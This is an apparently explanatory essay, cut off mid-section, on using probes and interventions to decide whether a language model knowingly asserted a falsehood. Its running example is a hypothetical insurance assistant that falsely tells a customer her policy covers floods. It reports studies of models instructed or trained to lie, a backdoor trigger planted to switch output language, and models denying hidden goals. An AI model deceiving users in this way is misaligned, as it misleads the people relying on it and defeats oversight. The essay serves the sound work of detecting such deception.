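# Decodable and Causally Used Truth Signals as Proof That an AI Knowingly Asserted a Falsehood

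## What has to be shown, and what are probes and interventions?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes assert falsehoods. Often the model has the fact wrong, but in other cases its internal activity contains the correct information while it asserts the opposite. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, have methods for reading that activity and for altering it. Reading and altering produce different evidence, and the two are easy to confuse when judging whether an AI system knowingly asserted a falsehood.

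To illustrate the difference, suppose an insurer runs a customer assistant built on a language model. The assistant's instructions contain the customer's home policy, which includes the clause "This policy does not cover flood damage." When the customer asks whether the policy covers floods, the assistant replies, "Yes, your policy covers flood damage." After a flood, the insurer refuses the customer's claim, and the customer alleges that the assistant knew its answer was false. Everyone agrees that the answer was false. The allegation is about what happened inside the model when it produced the disputed answer.

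### From text to an answer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's list separately. Neither part overwrites the list. Each adds its result to what is already there:

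activation after a layer = activation before it + attention output + MLP output

An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one token position (the token's place in the text). The residual stream is the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. The small model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per position, so a 1,000-token policy would produce about 131 million numbers in its residual stream.

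The last step turns numbers back into text. The model multiplies the final layer's activation by a fixed matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). A function called softmax converts the logits to probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The model then samples a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

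Attention covers only the current and earlier positions, so only the last position has access to the whole text, and the model predicts the next token from there. In the flood case, the exclusion clause could therefore affect the word "Yes" only through the position just before it. Because the model samples its output, the same activations can produce "Yes" on one run and "No" on the next.

### Directions, probes and interventions

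A direction is a list of numbers, the same length as an activation, that specifies which of the activation's numbers rise and fall together. Much of the field works on the hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls this a useful approximation that holds in some settings. A truth direction is one along which the activations for true and false statements separate.

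A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activations by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Information that a probe can recover is decodable. The probe is separate from the model and doesn't change what the model computes. An intervention is a change that an experimenter makes to an activation during a run, before the remaining layers run.

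Suppose an activation had only two numbers. The first is positive when the statement "your policy covers flood damage" is true and negative when it is false. The second measures how strongly the conversation calls for a reassuring reply. Just before the disputed answer, the activation is (−2, 3). The truth direction is (1, 0), so a probe computes −2 × 1 + 3 × 0 = −2. Because the result is negative, the probe classifies the statement as false.

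Suppose two models share this activation but compute logits from it differently. Both give "No" a logit of 0. In model A, the logit for "Yes" is the second number. In model B, it is the sum of the two numbers.

| What the experimenter does | Activation | Chance of "Yes", model A | Chance of "Yes", model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−2, 3) | 95% | 73% |
| Steering: adds −2 times the truth direction | (−4, 3) | 95% | 27% |
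| Ablation: removes the truth direction | (0, 3) | 95% | 95% |
| Activation patching: copies in the activation from a run where the policy covers floods | (2, 3) | 95% | 99% |

The probe gives the same reading for both models. Only the interventions show that model B uses the first number and model A does not. Information is causally used, as the first number is in model B, if changing it inside the model would change what the model does through the model's ordinary computation.

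In Model B, the information that the statement is false lowers the chance of a false "Yes" from 95% to 73%. So the model uses this information in the direction of honesty, but the customer still probably gets a false answer.

Real experiments are much messier. Researchers don't have a written rule for the logits. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that after researchers disable one component, later ones sometimes partly compensate.

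### Four claims inside "it knew"

The customer's allegation could mean any of the following.

1. **Information about the falsity was present.** The model's activations on conversations like this one contain something from which an observer could tell that the answer is false. Probes bear on this claim.
2. **The model uses that information in some of its behaviour.** Perhaps it quotes the exclusion correctly to other customers, and would stop doing so if the signal changed. Interventions across many prompts bear on this.
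3. **The information was available when the model produced the disputed answer.** This concerns one run, and a place in the network from which the answer could still draw. The natural test is a probe reading on the activations from that run, with interventions at the same place to check that later layers respond to changes there.
4. **The information shaped that answer.** The test is to rerun the disputed conversation, alter the truth signal and nothing else, and see whether the answer or its probability changes.

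The fourth claim implies the other three, but none of those implies the fourth, and neither do the second and third together. For example, the assistant might quote the exclusion to most customers, and the exclusion might be decodable just before this "Yes", even though the "Yes" came from a general habit of agreeing.

The gap between a signal's presence and its use is well documented. Hu and colleagues cite work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised the object. The same gap appears in language models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether directions for relations between narrower and broader concepts could be both decoded and used to control a model's word predictions. In Qwen3 14B, decoding often worked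 reasonably well, but the same directions gave only weak control. For this reason, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, recommend using probes only to generate hypotheses about what a model uses, and interventions to confirm them.

A probe can also miss a signal that the model uses. Kulumba and colleagues studied a model with a planted trigger, a three-word Latin phrase that switches its output from English to French. They trained probes on ordinary French and English text, and through much of the middle and later layers those probes classified the triggered activations as English. Yet corrupting the activation at the last position, at any layer, prevented the switch. This intervention is blunt, because it destroys everything else at that position, and it also damaged the model's other abilities. But they also copied the last position's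 activation from a triggered run into a run with a corrupted trigger, which restored the French output when done after the early layers had assembled the signal. So in the flood case, a probe's failure to find a signal would not show that the model has none.

The third claim has evidence from a task similar to the flood case. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) uses prompts that assign a task to each of several names, add some distracting text and then ask for one name's task. The prompt contains the correct fact, just as the assistant's instructions contain the exclusion in the flood case. On trials where the model gpt-oss-20B answered wrongly, a probe at the end of the question still identified the right task 73% of the time, well above the rate expected from guessing among the listed tasks. This suggests that the information was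 present in the model just before it answered, but doesn't show what the model did with it.

The fourth claim is the hardest to establish because most experiments report averages. Sharkey and colleagues note that a circuit, the set of components that researchers identify as carrying out a task, can approximate a model's average behaviour on the task well but its behaviour on individual examples badly. Interventions that succeed over a thousand insurance questions are therefore weaker evidence about this customer's question than they appear.

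### Four accounts of the flood answer

At least four stories fit the words that the customer saw.

**A lie that depends on the truth.** The model registered the exclusion, and the exclusion helped to produce the denial, perhaps because the instructions also told the assistant to keep customers from cancelling. All four claims hold. But the dependence may be hard to see from outside, because an assistant with those instructions would also answer "Yes", truthfully, if the policy did cover floods. The exclusion's influence might be visible only in the wording, for instance if the reply avoids quoting the policy.

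Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) give a similar example in *Can LLMs Lie?* of an AI salesperson that fully knows a product's weaknesses and misleads the buyer anyway. In their experiments, they told a model to lie about simple facts, such as the capital of Australia. When they switched off 12 of its 1,024 attention heads (the units that make up the attention parts), its rate of false answers fell to the level of its ordinary mistakes. The correct answers must have been recoverable during those runs, and the 12 heads clearly mattered to the lying. But the heads may have carried the instruction to lie rather than the truth about Australia, so the result does not establish that the model used the truth to compose the lie.

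**A scripted line that the model represents as false.** Suppose the insurer had trained the assistant to open every answer about cover with "Yes, your policy covers" and then repeat the customer's words. The model could represent the resulting sentence as false up to the moment it produces it, but still produce it because of the script. The first and third claims would hold and the fourth would fail. This is model A in the table, and its probe readings can be identical to those of the dependent lie.

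In this case, the model extracted the exclusion from the policy but did not use it in its answer. Researchers have seen similar failures. *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (2024) found that probes could locate the relevant item in a long prompt almost perfectly even when the model answered wrongly. *Inside-Out* (2025) found cases where a model ranked the correct answer above every incorrect candidate but never generated it in 1,000 attempts.

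Information can reach a model's output scores without changing its answer. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time. A probe separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96, meaning it had a 96% chance of ranking a random valid conclusion above a random invalid one (guessing would give 50%). The gap between the model's logits for "YES" and "NO" did nearly as well, at 0.89. The logits therefore carried information about validity, but a strong bias towards "YES" kept it from affecting the answer. When Villuri and colleagues shifted the cut-off between the two answers, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%.

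Ravulapalli and Chadha make the same point with an artificial example. Adapted to the flood case, the logit for "covered" is always 0, and the logit for "not covered" is −1 when the policy excludes floods and −2 when it includes them. A model that picks the higher logit always answers "covered", even though the exclusion can be read exactly from the second logit. If the model samples instead, the exclusion raises the chance of "not covered" from 12% to 27%. The fourth claim then holds only in a weak sense, because the information changed the odds but the customer still heard "covered".

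**An honest false belief.** The model misread the clause, or confused it with another policy's, and represented its answer as true. The exclusion was in the prompt, but the model had no internal "false" signal to use or ignore. *Did you lie?* (2026), a comparison of lie detectors, does not count this as a lie, because its definition requires the assistant to believe the statement is false when it makes it. Researchers cannot yet apply such a definition to some systems. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes honesty as "operationally undefined" where researchers cannot tell what, if anything, a model assesses to be true.

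The transcript may not show whether a model lied, either. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, compared two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. Only one had been trained to have it, so the same denial was a lie from that model and honest from the other. A probe on their activations distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.995.

In their wider work, Hollinsworth and colleagues count a model as believing a fact if they have any of three kinds of evidence: the context contains clear evidence for the fact, the model asserts it once the experimenter removes a pressure to deny it, or the model's training required it to absorb the fact. By the first criterion, the flood answer is a knowing falsehood even without a probe, because the instructions state the exclusion. This is a sensible way to label 163,016 training examples, assuming that a competent model takes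 in what its prompt plainly states. But the customer's allegation depends on whether the model did take in the clause, and this criterion would count a model that misread it as knowing too.

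## Must knowledge shape an answer for the falsehood to be knowing?

Suppose the customer proves that the flood exclusion could be decoded from the assistant's activations just before it answered, and that the assistant relies on the same signal when it answers other customers correctly. But suppose she can't prove that the signal affected the "Yes" she received. Whether the assistant knew its answer was false then depends on what knowing requires, which no experiment can decide.

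### When does a signal count as a belief?

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements, each a matter of degree, for counting a model's internal signal as belief-like. Accuracy means that the signal's readings are mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs, such as what a plainly worded policy covers. Coherence means that the readings are consistent with one another. If "the policy covers floods" reads as false, "the policy does not cover floods" should read as true, and rephrasing either sentence should not change its reading. Uniformity means that one way of reading the signal works across subjects, such as capital cities and insurance. Use means that the model tends to draw on the signal, as one would on a belief, when it works out what to say.

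A high score on a test set shows only that a probe is accurate. Herrmann and Levinstein consider this insufficient because researchers can train and test probes only on statements they can label with confidence. Among those statements, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or widely believed, and the probe could be tracking any of them. Some early truth probes failed on sentences containing "not". Coherence doesn't rule these properties out either. The probability that a sentence is both true and widely believed, and the probability that it isn't, add up to 1, just as they do for truth alone.

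The requirement that a model use its truth signal comes from the idea that beliefs guide action. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that has to recommend taking an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. Normally it recommends the umbrella. An experimenter then pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper because it would give at least some temporary protection, this is evidence that the model was using the signal as a belief. The newspaper is a worse choice, but a reasonable one for someone who no longer believes that umbrellas help keep people dry. If the model produced gibberish instead, that would show only that the intervention had broken something.

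It is also hard to test whether a model uses a truth signal. If an experimenter edits the activation for "People" from plural to singular, the model should start to favour "is" over "are" as the next word. The effect of editing a belief is harder to predict because it depends on what the model is doing. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a truthful model and a deceptive one both do better with true beliefs but behave quite differently. Changing the flood signal from "not covered" to "covered" would switch an honest assistant from "No" to "Yes", but an assistant trying to keep customers would answer "Yes" in both cases.

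The requirement is only that the signal tends to guide the assistant's answers. A signal that guides most of the assistant's answers about cover therefore meets the requirement, even if it did not affect the answer the customer received.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, offers a similar account of when activations represent a property of the input. They must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the activations to get the property wrong. She measures information with a standard formula:

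I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here Z is the property, h is the activation and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The formula gives how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the property. If half of all policies exclude floods, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe's expected cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probe gives the right label less probability, can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty, H(Z | h). So if a probe's expected cross-entropy is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about the exclusion. But this calculation doesn't involve the later layers or the model's answer.

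To establish use, Harding requires an intervention. The experimenter reduces the information about the property, leaves everything else in the activation unchanged, and checks whether the output gets worse by the standards of the task. Reducing the information is difficult because nobody knows how the later layers decode it, so the experimenter has to reduce it for every plausible probe, including those that nobody has trained. Leaving everything else unchanged is difficult because one activation carries information about many properties. In Harding's example, a model fills the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us". An intervention meant to remove only the information about whether the nouns are singular or plural might also disrupt the model's analysis of the sentence. If the model then chose the wrong verb, the experimenter would wrongly conclude that it had been using the information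 about number.

Harding defines use separately for each input, so a model can use a signal on one prompt but not on another. Applied to the disputed conversation, her definition is much more demanding than Herrmann and Levinstein's "tends to", because the signal must have affected this particular answer. If the task is to answer truthfully, model B, one of the two invented models in the earlier table, meets her definition because removing the truth direction cuts the chance of a correct "No" from 27% to 5%. Model A doesn't meet it, because removing the direction changes nothing.

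The condition about getting the property wrong separates a model that misrepresents the exclusion from one that doesn't represent it at all. To test for misrepresentation, the experimenter moves the signal towards the truth and checks whether the answer improves. It should improve if the assistant misread the clause, but not if the assistant was reciting a script, because then the signal was already right.

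Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses a street map of Toronto to distinguish information from representation. The map carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but for somebody finding their way around the city, it represents streets, not ink. Yetman also denies that a representation has to lead to success. Someone who lines up the map's compass the wrong way round will reliably get lost by using the map. Similarly, a liar uses the truth to reliably produce false statements.

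Use on other occasions also matters because, according to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025), an internal state often gets its meaning from its causal role. The paper considers a network that judges whether two things are the same. If two different things put the network into the state that matching things ordinarily produce, and it then answers wrongly, it is natural to say that the network misrepresented them as the same. This description relies on what the state ordinarily does. In the same way, a number in the assistant's activations can mean "not covered" on the disputed run because of what such numbers do on other runs. If they never had any effect, the probe might have found only a by-product of processing the policy.

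### Can a model believe anything?

The insurer could object that none of this matters, because language models don't have beliefs. In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann answer two well-known versions of this objection. Emily Bender and colleagues called a language model a "stochastic parrot" that stitches together word forms according to their probabilities, without reference to meaning. Murray Shanahan allows that a model contains knowledge, but only as an encyclopedia does. To say that Wikipedia "knows" that Burundi is south of Rwanda is to speak figuratively.

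Both arguments start from the fact that a model fundamentally predicts the next token, and draw a conclusion about how it does so. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that the conclusion doesn't follow. An investor may care only about her returns, but she still forms beliefs about companies because they help her make money. Keeping track of what is true might help a model predict text in the same way. They don't claim that it must. In some environments accurate beliefs bring no advantage, and in others it is better to have no beliefs at all, so they treat the question as largely empirical.

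Shanahan's comparison is still useful for the flood case. An encyclopedia contains the truth about Burundi, but nothing in it uses that truth to determine what is printed next. If the exclusion were decodable from the assistant's activations but never affected anything it told anyone, the comparison would fit the assistant well. Evidence that the assistant used this information in its answers would show that the comparison doesn't fit.

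The customer can also make her allegation without the word "belief". In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) suggests a broader category, "generalized propositional attitudes", that doesn't require a mind. He argues that even a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and aims for 70. In these terms, the allegation is that the assistant represented its answer as false and gave it anyway. Researchers could test this without settling whether the assistant has a mind or whether anyone could reasonably blame it.

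### The press officer and the forgetful witness

Even if the assistant has something like a belief about the exclusion, that belief may have played no part in the disputed answer. Two cases about people help show whether this matters.

A company gives its press officer a statement saying that a product passed its safety tests, but he knows that it failed. He reads the statement out, as he would have if he had thought it was true, because reading out statements is his job. Most people would still say that he lied, or at least (if he didn't intend to mislead anyone, which needs separate evidence) that he knowingly said something false. So it is too strong to require that the knowledge caused the false words.

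The verdict on the press officer doesn't seem to depend on whether his knowledge left some trace, such as a slight hesitation, because he would be no more honest if he read the statement smoothly than if he stumbled.

A better reply is that the press officer could have refused. His knowledge gave him a reason to stop, and he was able to act on it. This seems partly right, and it explains why a loudspeaker playing the same statement doesn't lie, even if the computer it is attached to also stores the test results. But it creates a difficulty for the customer, because if the assistant's truth signal could never affect its answer to a question about floods, however she phrased it, the assistant is more like the loudspeaker than the press officer. So it matters how the assistant responds when the conversation changes in ordinary ways. It might correct itself when she asks "Are you sure?", or give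 the right answer when she asks it to quote the clause first. If interventions show that the truth signal causes those corrections, the comparison with the press officer is fair.

Suppose a witness testifies that a car was blue. She once learned that it was green, and told a friend so at the time, but this doesn't come to mind while she is testifying. She is mistaken, not lying. The fact may still be in her memory, and she has used it before, but she speaks falsely and knowingly only if the knowledge is available to her when she speaks.

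Chalmers distinguishes dispositional beliefs, which a person has even while they are inactive, from occurrent beliefs, which are active at the time. People believe that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep, so that belief can be dispositional without being occurrent. The witness's belief is dispositional at most, while the press officer's is occurrent. Chalmers adds that a neural network would encode dispositional attitudes in its weights, the fixed numbers that training produces, and occurrent ones in its activations.

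It matters where in the activations a probe finds the information. Suppose the exclusion is decodable at the tokens of the clause, a thousand tokens back, but attention never carries it forward to the position where the model produces "Yes". The assistant then resembles the witness, even though the information was in its activations during that run. A probe that reads from the last position, before the layers that settle the answer, gives much better evidence that the information was available.

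| Speaker | Uses the fact on other occasions | Has it available when speaking | The fact shapes the words | Knowing falsehood? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loudspeaker playing a false statement | No | No | No | No |
| Witness who doesn't recall the fact | Yes | No | No | No |
| Press officer reading a script | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Seller who invents a story to hide a defect | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

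The loudspeaker case supports requiring that knowledge be used somewhere, because otherwise there is only stored information. The witness case supports requiring that the knowledge be available at the time. None of these cases supports requiring that it be used in the particular answer, because the press officer and the seller get the same verdict. These are intuitions about people, though, and someone who thinks the press officer merely passes on his employer's lie may draw the line elsewhere.

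The customer can show that the falsehood was knowing without proving that the exclusion shaped the disputed answer. That proof would still help her, because it could distinguish an assistant that made up a lie from one that repeated a stock answer, which affects how serious the conduct was and what the insurer needs to fix.

### Knowledge in the files

Courts decide similar questions about people and companies. The US federal perjury statute covers a witness who willfully states something material that he doesn't believe to be true, so a witness who misremembers is not guilty. Fraud in English law has required a false statement made knowingly, without belief in its truth, or recklessly since the House of Lords decided *Derry v Peek* in 1889. Both rules concern the speaker's attitude to the statement and don't mention whether that attitude changed what the speaker said.

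According to Sarch, in *Knowledge, Recklessness and the Connection Requirement Between Actus Reus and Mens Rea*, a general principle of criminal law is that the guilty state of mind (mens rea) must "concur with" or "actuate" the guilty act (actus reus). These are different requirements, and Sugarman (2026), in *Connecting Mens Rea and Actus Reus*, finds conflicting theories of the connection in court decisions and legal scholarship. One theory requires only that the state of mind overlap in time with the act, while another requires it to cause the act in a particular way. The press officer's knowledge overlapped with his statement but didn't cause it, although his intention to read it out did. Sarch notes that lawyers have discussed the connection mostly for intent and far less for knowledge, and argues that one of the few worked-out proposals for knowledge, which relies on what would have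 happened otherwise, faces problems. The law therefore has no settled rule that knowledge must help cause the act.

The closest legal parallel to a probe reading comes from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). In 1960 the *Times* printed an advertisement supporting Martin Luther King and the student protests in the American South. It contained several errors, including a claim that the police had arrested King seven times, when they had arrested him four times. L. B. Sullivan, the commissioner in charge of the police in Montgomery, Alabama, sued for libel. To win, he had to show "actual malice", meaning that the newspaper knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were.

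The New York Times published the advertisement without checking it against stories in its files that contradicted it. The US Supreme Court ruled that the "mere presence of the stories in the files" did not establish that the Times "knew" the advertisement was false. The required state of mind had to be "brought home" to the people responsible for publishing it. They had relied on the good reputation of the advertisement's sponsors and on a letter from someone they considered responsible. The Court concluded that the evidence showed negligence at most.

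Like the files, a probe reading shows where contradicting information existed, but not that it reached whatever produced the statement. The analogy is loose, because the Court was deciding which people in a company had to know, and a language model has no employees. The nearest equivalent is to show that the exclusion had reached the part of the network producing the answer. The files were also separate from the work of publishing the advertisement, while the assistant processed the exclusion in the same run as the customer's question.

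In that respect, the flood case is closer to a later dispute about the same newspaper. In 2017 the Times published an editorial that linked a 2011 shooting to a map from Sarah Palin's political action committee, though nobody had established such a link. The opinion editor, James Bennet, added the claim while revising a colleague's draft. The Second Circuit's *Palin v. New York Times Co* (2024) records that an assistant had sent him earlier Times articles, one of which called it "facile and mistaken" to attribute the shooting directly to Republicans or Tea Party members. So the person who added the claim had received information that contradicted it.

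This still didn't prove that he knew. The appeals court ordered a new trial, partly because the trial judge had ignored inferences that a reasonable juror could have drawn in Palin's favour. It also ruled that jurors should have seen other articles casting doubt on the link. The ABA Journal's *2nd Circuit cites push notifications to jurors* reported that Bennet said he "must have read" them. Having read something is evidence of knowing it later, but it isn't proof, because people can forget, as the forgetful witness did. At the retrial, according to JURIST's *US jury finds New York Times not liable for libel* (2025), jurors had to decide what Bennet knew or recklessly disregarded "at the time he revised the editorial". They found the newspaper not liable.

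Recklessness could be easier for the customer to prove than knowledge. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the US Supreme Court held that a publisher is reckless only if it actually had serious doubts about the truth of the statement. Failing to investigate when a prudent person would have is not enough. The nearest equivalent in a model might be a truth signal that a probe reads as uncertain, although that uncertainty may come from the probe rather than the model. The Court also held that a publisher's own testimony of good faith is not conclusive, which seems a sensible rule for an assistant's account of itself too.

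The Supreme Court made these libel rules demanding to protect criticism of public officials and public figures. The rules don't govern a customer's complaint about her insurance, but the kind of knowledge that Sullivan and Palin had to prove applies there too. The responsible people had to have that knowledge in mind at the time, but neither plaintiff had to show that it changed what the newspaper printed.

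The customer's legal claim would be against the insurer in any case. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) explain in *Operational Agency* that current law treats an AI system as property, which cannot itself be liable. They propose that courts treat a system's observable characteristics as evidence about the people behind it, for example by using its pursuit of a goal as a proxy for intent. If experiments showed that the assistant had recited a trained script while its activations represented the answer as false, the court would need to find out who trained it on that script and whether they knew that some of the policies excluded floods.

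## What does an accurate truth probe prove?

The customer would probably begin with a truth probe, the simplest way to argue that the assistant's activations represented its answer as false. But a probe can classify nearly every test statement correctly by detecting something other than truth, so its value as evidence depends on how researchers trained and tested it.

### Training and testing

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's truth probe, one of the earliest. Azaria and Mitchell had collected 6,084 statements on six subjects and labelled each one true ("Tripoli is a city in Libya") or false ("Rome is the name of a country"). Levinstein and Herrmann ran the statements through Meta's LLaMA 30B model and recorded the activation in a late layer at each statement's last word, the only word processed with the whole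 statement available.

The next step is to fit the probe. Azaria and Mitchell's was a small neural network, but most truth probes are linear and compute

score = w·h + b

Here h is the activation, w is the list of weights, w·h is the weighted sum, and the constant b moves the cut-off between "true" and "false". The formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) converts the score to a probability that the statement is true. Fitting adjusts w and b until these probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. In the earlier example with two numbers, the score of −2 converts to a probability of 12%.

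Finally, researchers test the probe on statements that they left out of the fitting. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains lie probes on about 450 statements for each model, and each statement appears in 6 to 12 conversations. The study splits the data by statement because a random split of the conversations would put the same statement in both the training set and the test set, and the probe could score well by memorizing it. Azaria and Mitchell went further and held out a whole subject at a time, training on five and testing on the sixth.

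### Control tasks

Even a good score on new examples may reflect what the probe learned more than what the model computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if activations preserve the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from them, even if the model did none of the computation for that task.

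They trained probes to label words as nouns, verbs and so on from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. As a control, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels at random and used that label for every occurrence of the word. These labels follow no pattern, so ELMo could not have represented them, and a probe could get them right only by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

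A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26 points. A more flexible probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The flexible probe was slightly more accurate on the real labels, but it could have learned almost any labelling.

An expert in the flood case could run the same check by flipping a coin to label each kind of damage (flood, fire, theft) and training the probe on those labels. If the probe learned the random labels nearly as well as the real ones, its accuracy on the real ones would reveal little about the assistant.

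Truth probes don't seem to need much flexibility. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compared linear and more flexible probes for detecting false output across 12 model-dataset pairs. The flexible probes never beat the linear ones by more than 0.01 AUROC.

Random labels can expose a probe that has memorised its training data, but not one that has learned some other property that accompanies truth in the training set. Barez and colleagues' survey therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property in question.

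### The trouble with "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann found a serious case of this problem. Their probes, trained on other subjects, classified 81–83% of science statements correctly, depending on the layer. Accuracy fell to 37–41%, which is worse than guessing, on negated versions of some of these statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". New probes trained on all the original statements plus 550 negated ones about companies still reached only 53–60% on the negated science statements.

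A method that needs no labels did no better. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) trains a probe to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1, one high and the other low. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried this on their sentences, the probes met the requirement almost perfectly but were right only 50–57% of the time. Most had learned to detect the word "not". Probes at the last layer gave plain sentences an average probability of 0.97 and negated sentences 0.04.

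These results are out of date. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, credits Lennart Bürger and colleagues with explaining the failure in 2024. In their account, a direction learned only from sentences without negation mixes truth with something that depends on whether the sentence is negated.

A little algebra shows how that could happen. Let t be +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for a plain sentence and −1 for a negated one. Then t × p records whether the sentence would be true without its "not". Suppose the activations carry both quantities and the probe computes

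score = c·t + d·(t × p)

On plain sentences p is 1, so the score is (c + d)·t, and we can't tell from the training data how much of the sum comes from c or d. On negated sentences the score is (c − d)·t. If c is 1 and d is 3, the probe gets every plain sentence right and every negated sentence wrong.

Adding negated sentences to the training set separates the two quantities, because they differ on those sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann's 550 negated sentences may have been too few, since they made up only about 3% of the training set. The flood exclusion is a negated sentence, so a probe with this fault could label it true when it is false, or false when it is true.

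### The ally and the rival

Jayabahu found a similar confusion in a setting much closer to lying. In his game, the model's instructions state a secret bit, for example "The access flag is currently set to 1." The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, and each prompt specifies which letter means 0 and which means 1, so no letter has a fixed meaning.

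Jayabahu trained Google's Gemma-2-9B by scoring its answers in a game. The model gained 1 point for a true answer to an ally and lost 1 for a false one. With a rival, it gained 1.5 points for a false answer and lost 2 for a true one. After training, the model answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation.

| Who asks | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
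| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on ally trials, perhaps because they have never caught the model lying. On those trials the secret bit and the prescribed answer are the same, so training a probe to detect either one produces the same w and b. The researcher can't tell from the training data which of the two the probe measures. The algebra is the same as for negation, with ally and rival in place of plain and negated.

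On rival trials the bit and the prescribed answer are always opposites. Switching from the bit to the prescribed answer turns every 1 into a 0 and every 0 into a 1, but leaves the scores alone. The chance that a 1 outscores a 0, which is what AUROC measures, therefore goes from x to 1 − x (a tie counts as half). So for any probe trained on ally trials and tested on rival trials,

AUROC for the truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

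A probe with an AUROC of 0.1 for truth and 0.9 for the prescribed answer may just be a good detector of what the model is supposed to say. Its low truth score therefore doesn't show that the model erased or hid the truth.

Jayabahu tested probes on the final layer, at the position just before the answer. Probes trained on ally trials averaged a truth AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials across three separately trained copies of the model, which means they ranked the trials almost perfectly backwards. Probes trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 for all three copies, on the same activations.

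The second set of probes could not have decoded the bit by combining the prescribed answer with the speaker's role. The bit is 1 when an ally should hear 1 or a rival should hear 0, and no weighted sum of answer and role separates those two cases from the other two.

Jayabahu acknowledges that training on both kinds of trial also meant training on about 700 examples instead of 350, and that he did not run a version with equal numbers. His result shows that the bit was recoverable, but not how much of the improvement came from including rivals.

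Training only on allies doesn't always fail. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, the ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969. In Gemma, ally-trained probes decoded the truth perfectly at earlier layers, but for one copy their AUROC had dropped to 0.354 by layer 26 and was 0 from layer 29 to the last layer, 42.

Suppose the insurer's expert trains a probe on honest conversations, in which the assistant correctly tells customers whether their policies cover floods. In those conversations, whether the policy covers floods always matches what the assistant is about to say. Just before the disputed "Yes", the probe reads "covered", and the expert concludes that the assistant misread the policy and answered honestly. But the probe may only have detected the coming "Yes". A reading of "not covered" at the same place would be more informative, because a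 probe that only tracked the coming answer would have read "covered".

The customer's expert could train a different probe and get the opposite result. Jayabahu worded an instruction to deceive rivals in 15 ways and gave each version to Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta. A probe trained on one wording's ally trials had a truth AUROC of 0.080 on that wording's rival trials, while a probe trained on another wording's ally trials scored 0.986 on the same rival trials. Both probes had classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so a court could not use a perfect record on honest conversations to decide which expert to believe.

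A better test would include false answers, with labels taken from the policy. Jayabahu warns that someone monitoring a model that has never been caught may have no such examples. In the flood case, they would be easy to make by instructing a copy of the assistant to misdescribe policies it can read.

### A copy of the clause

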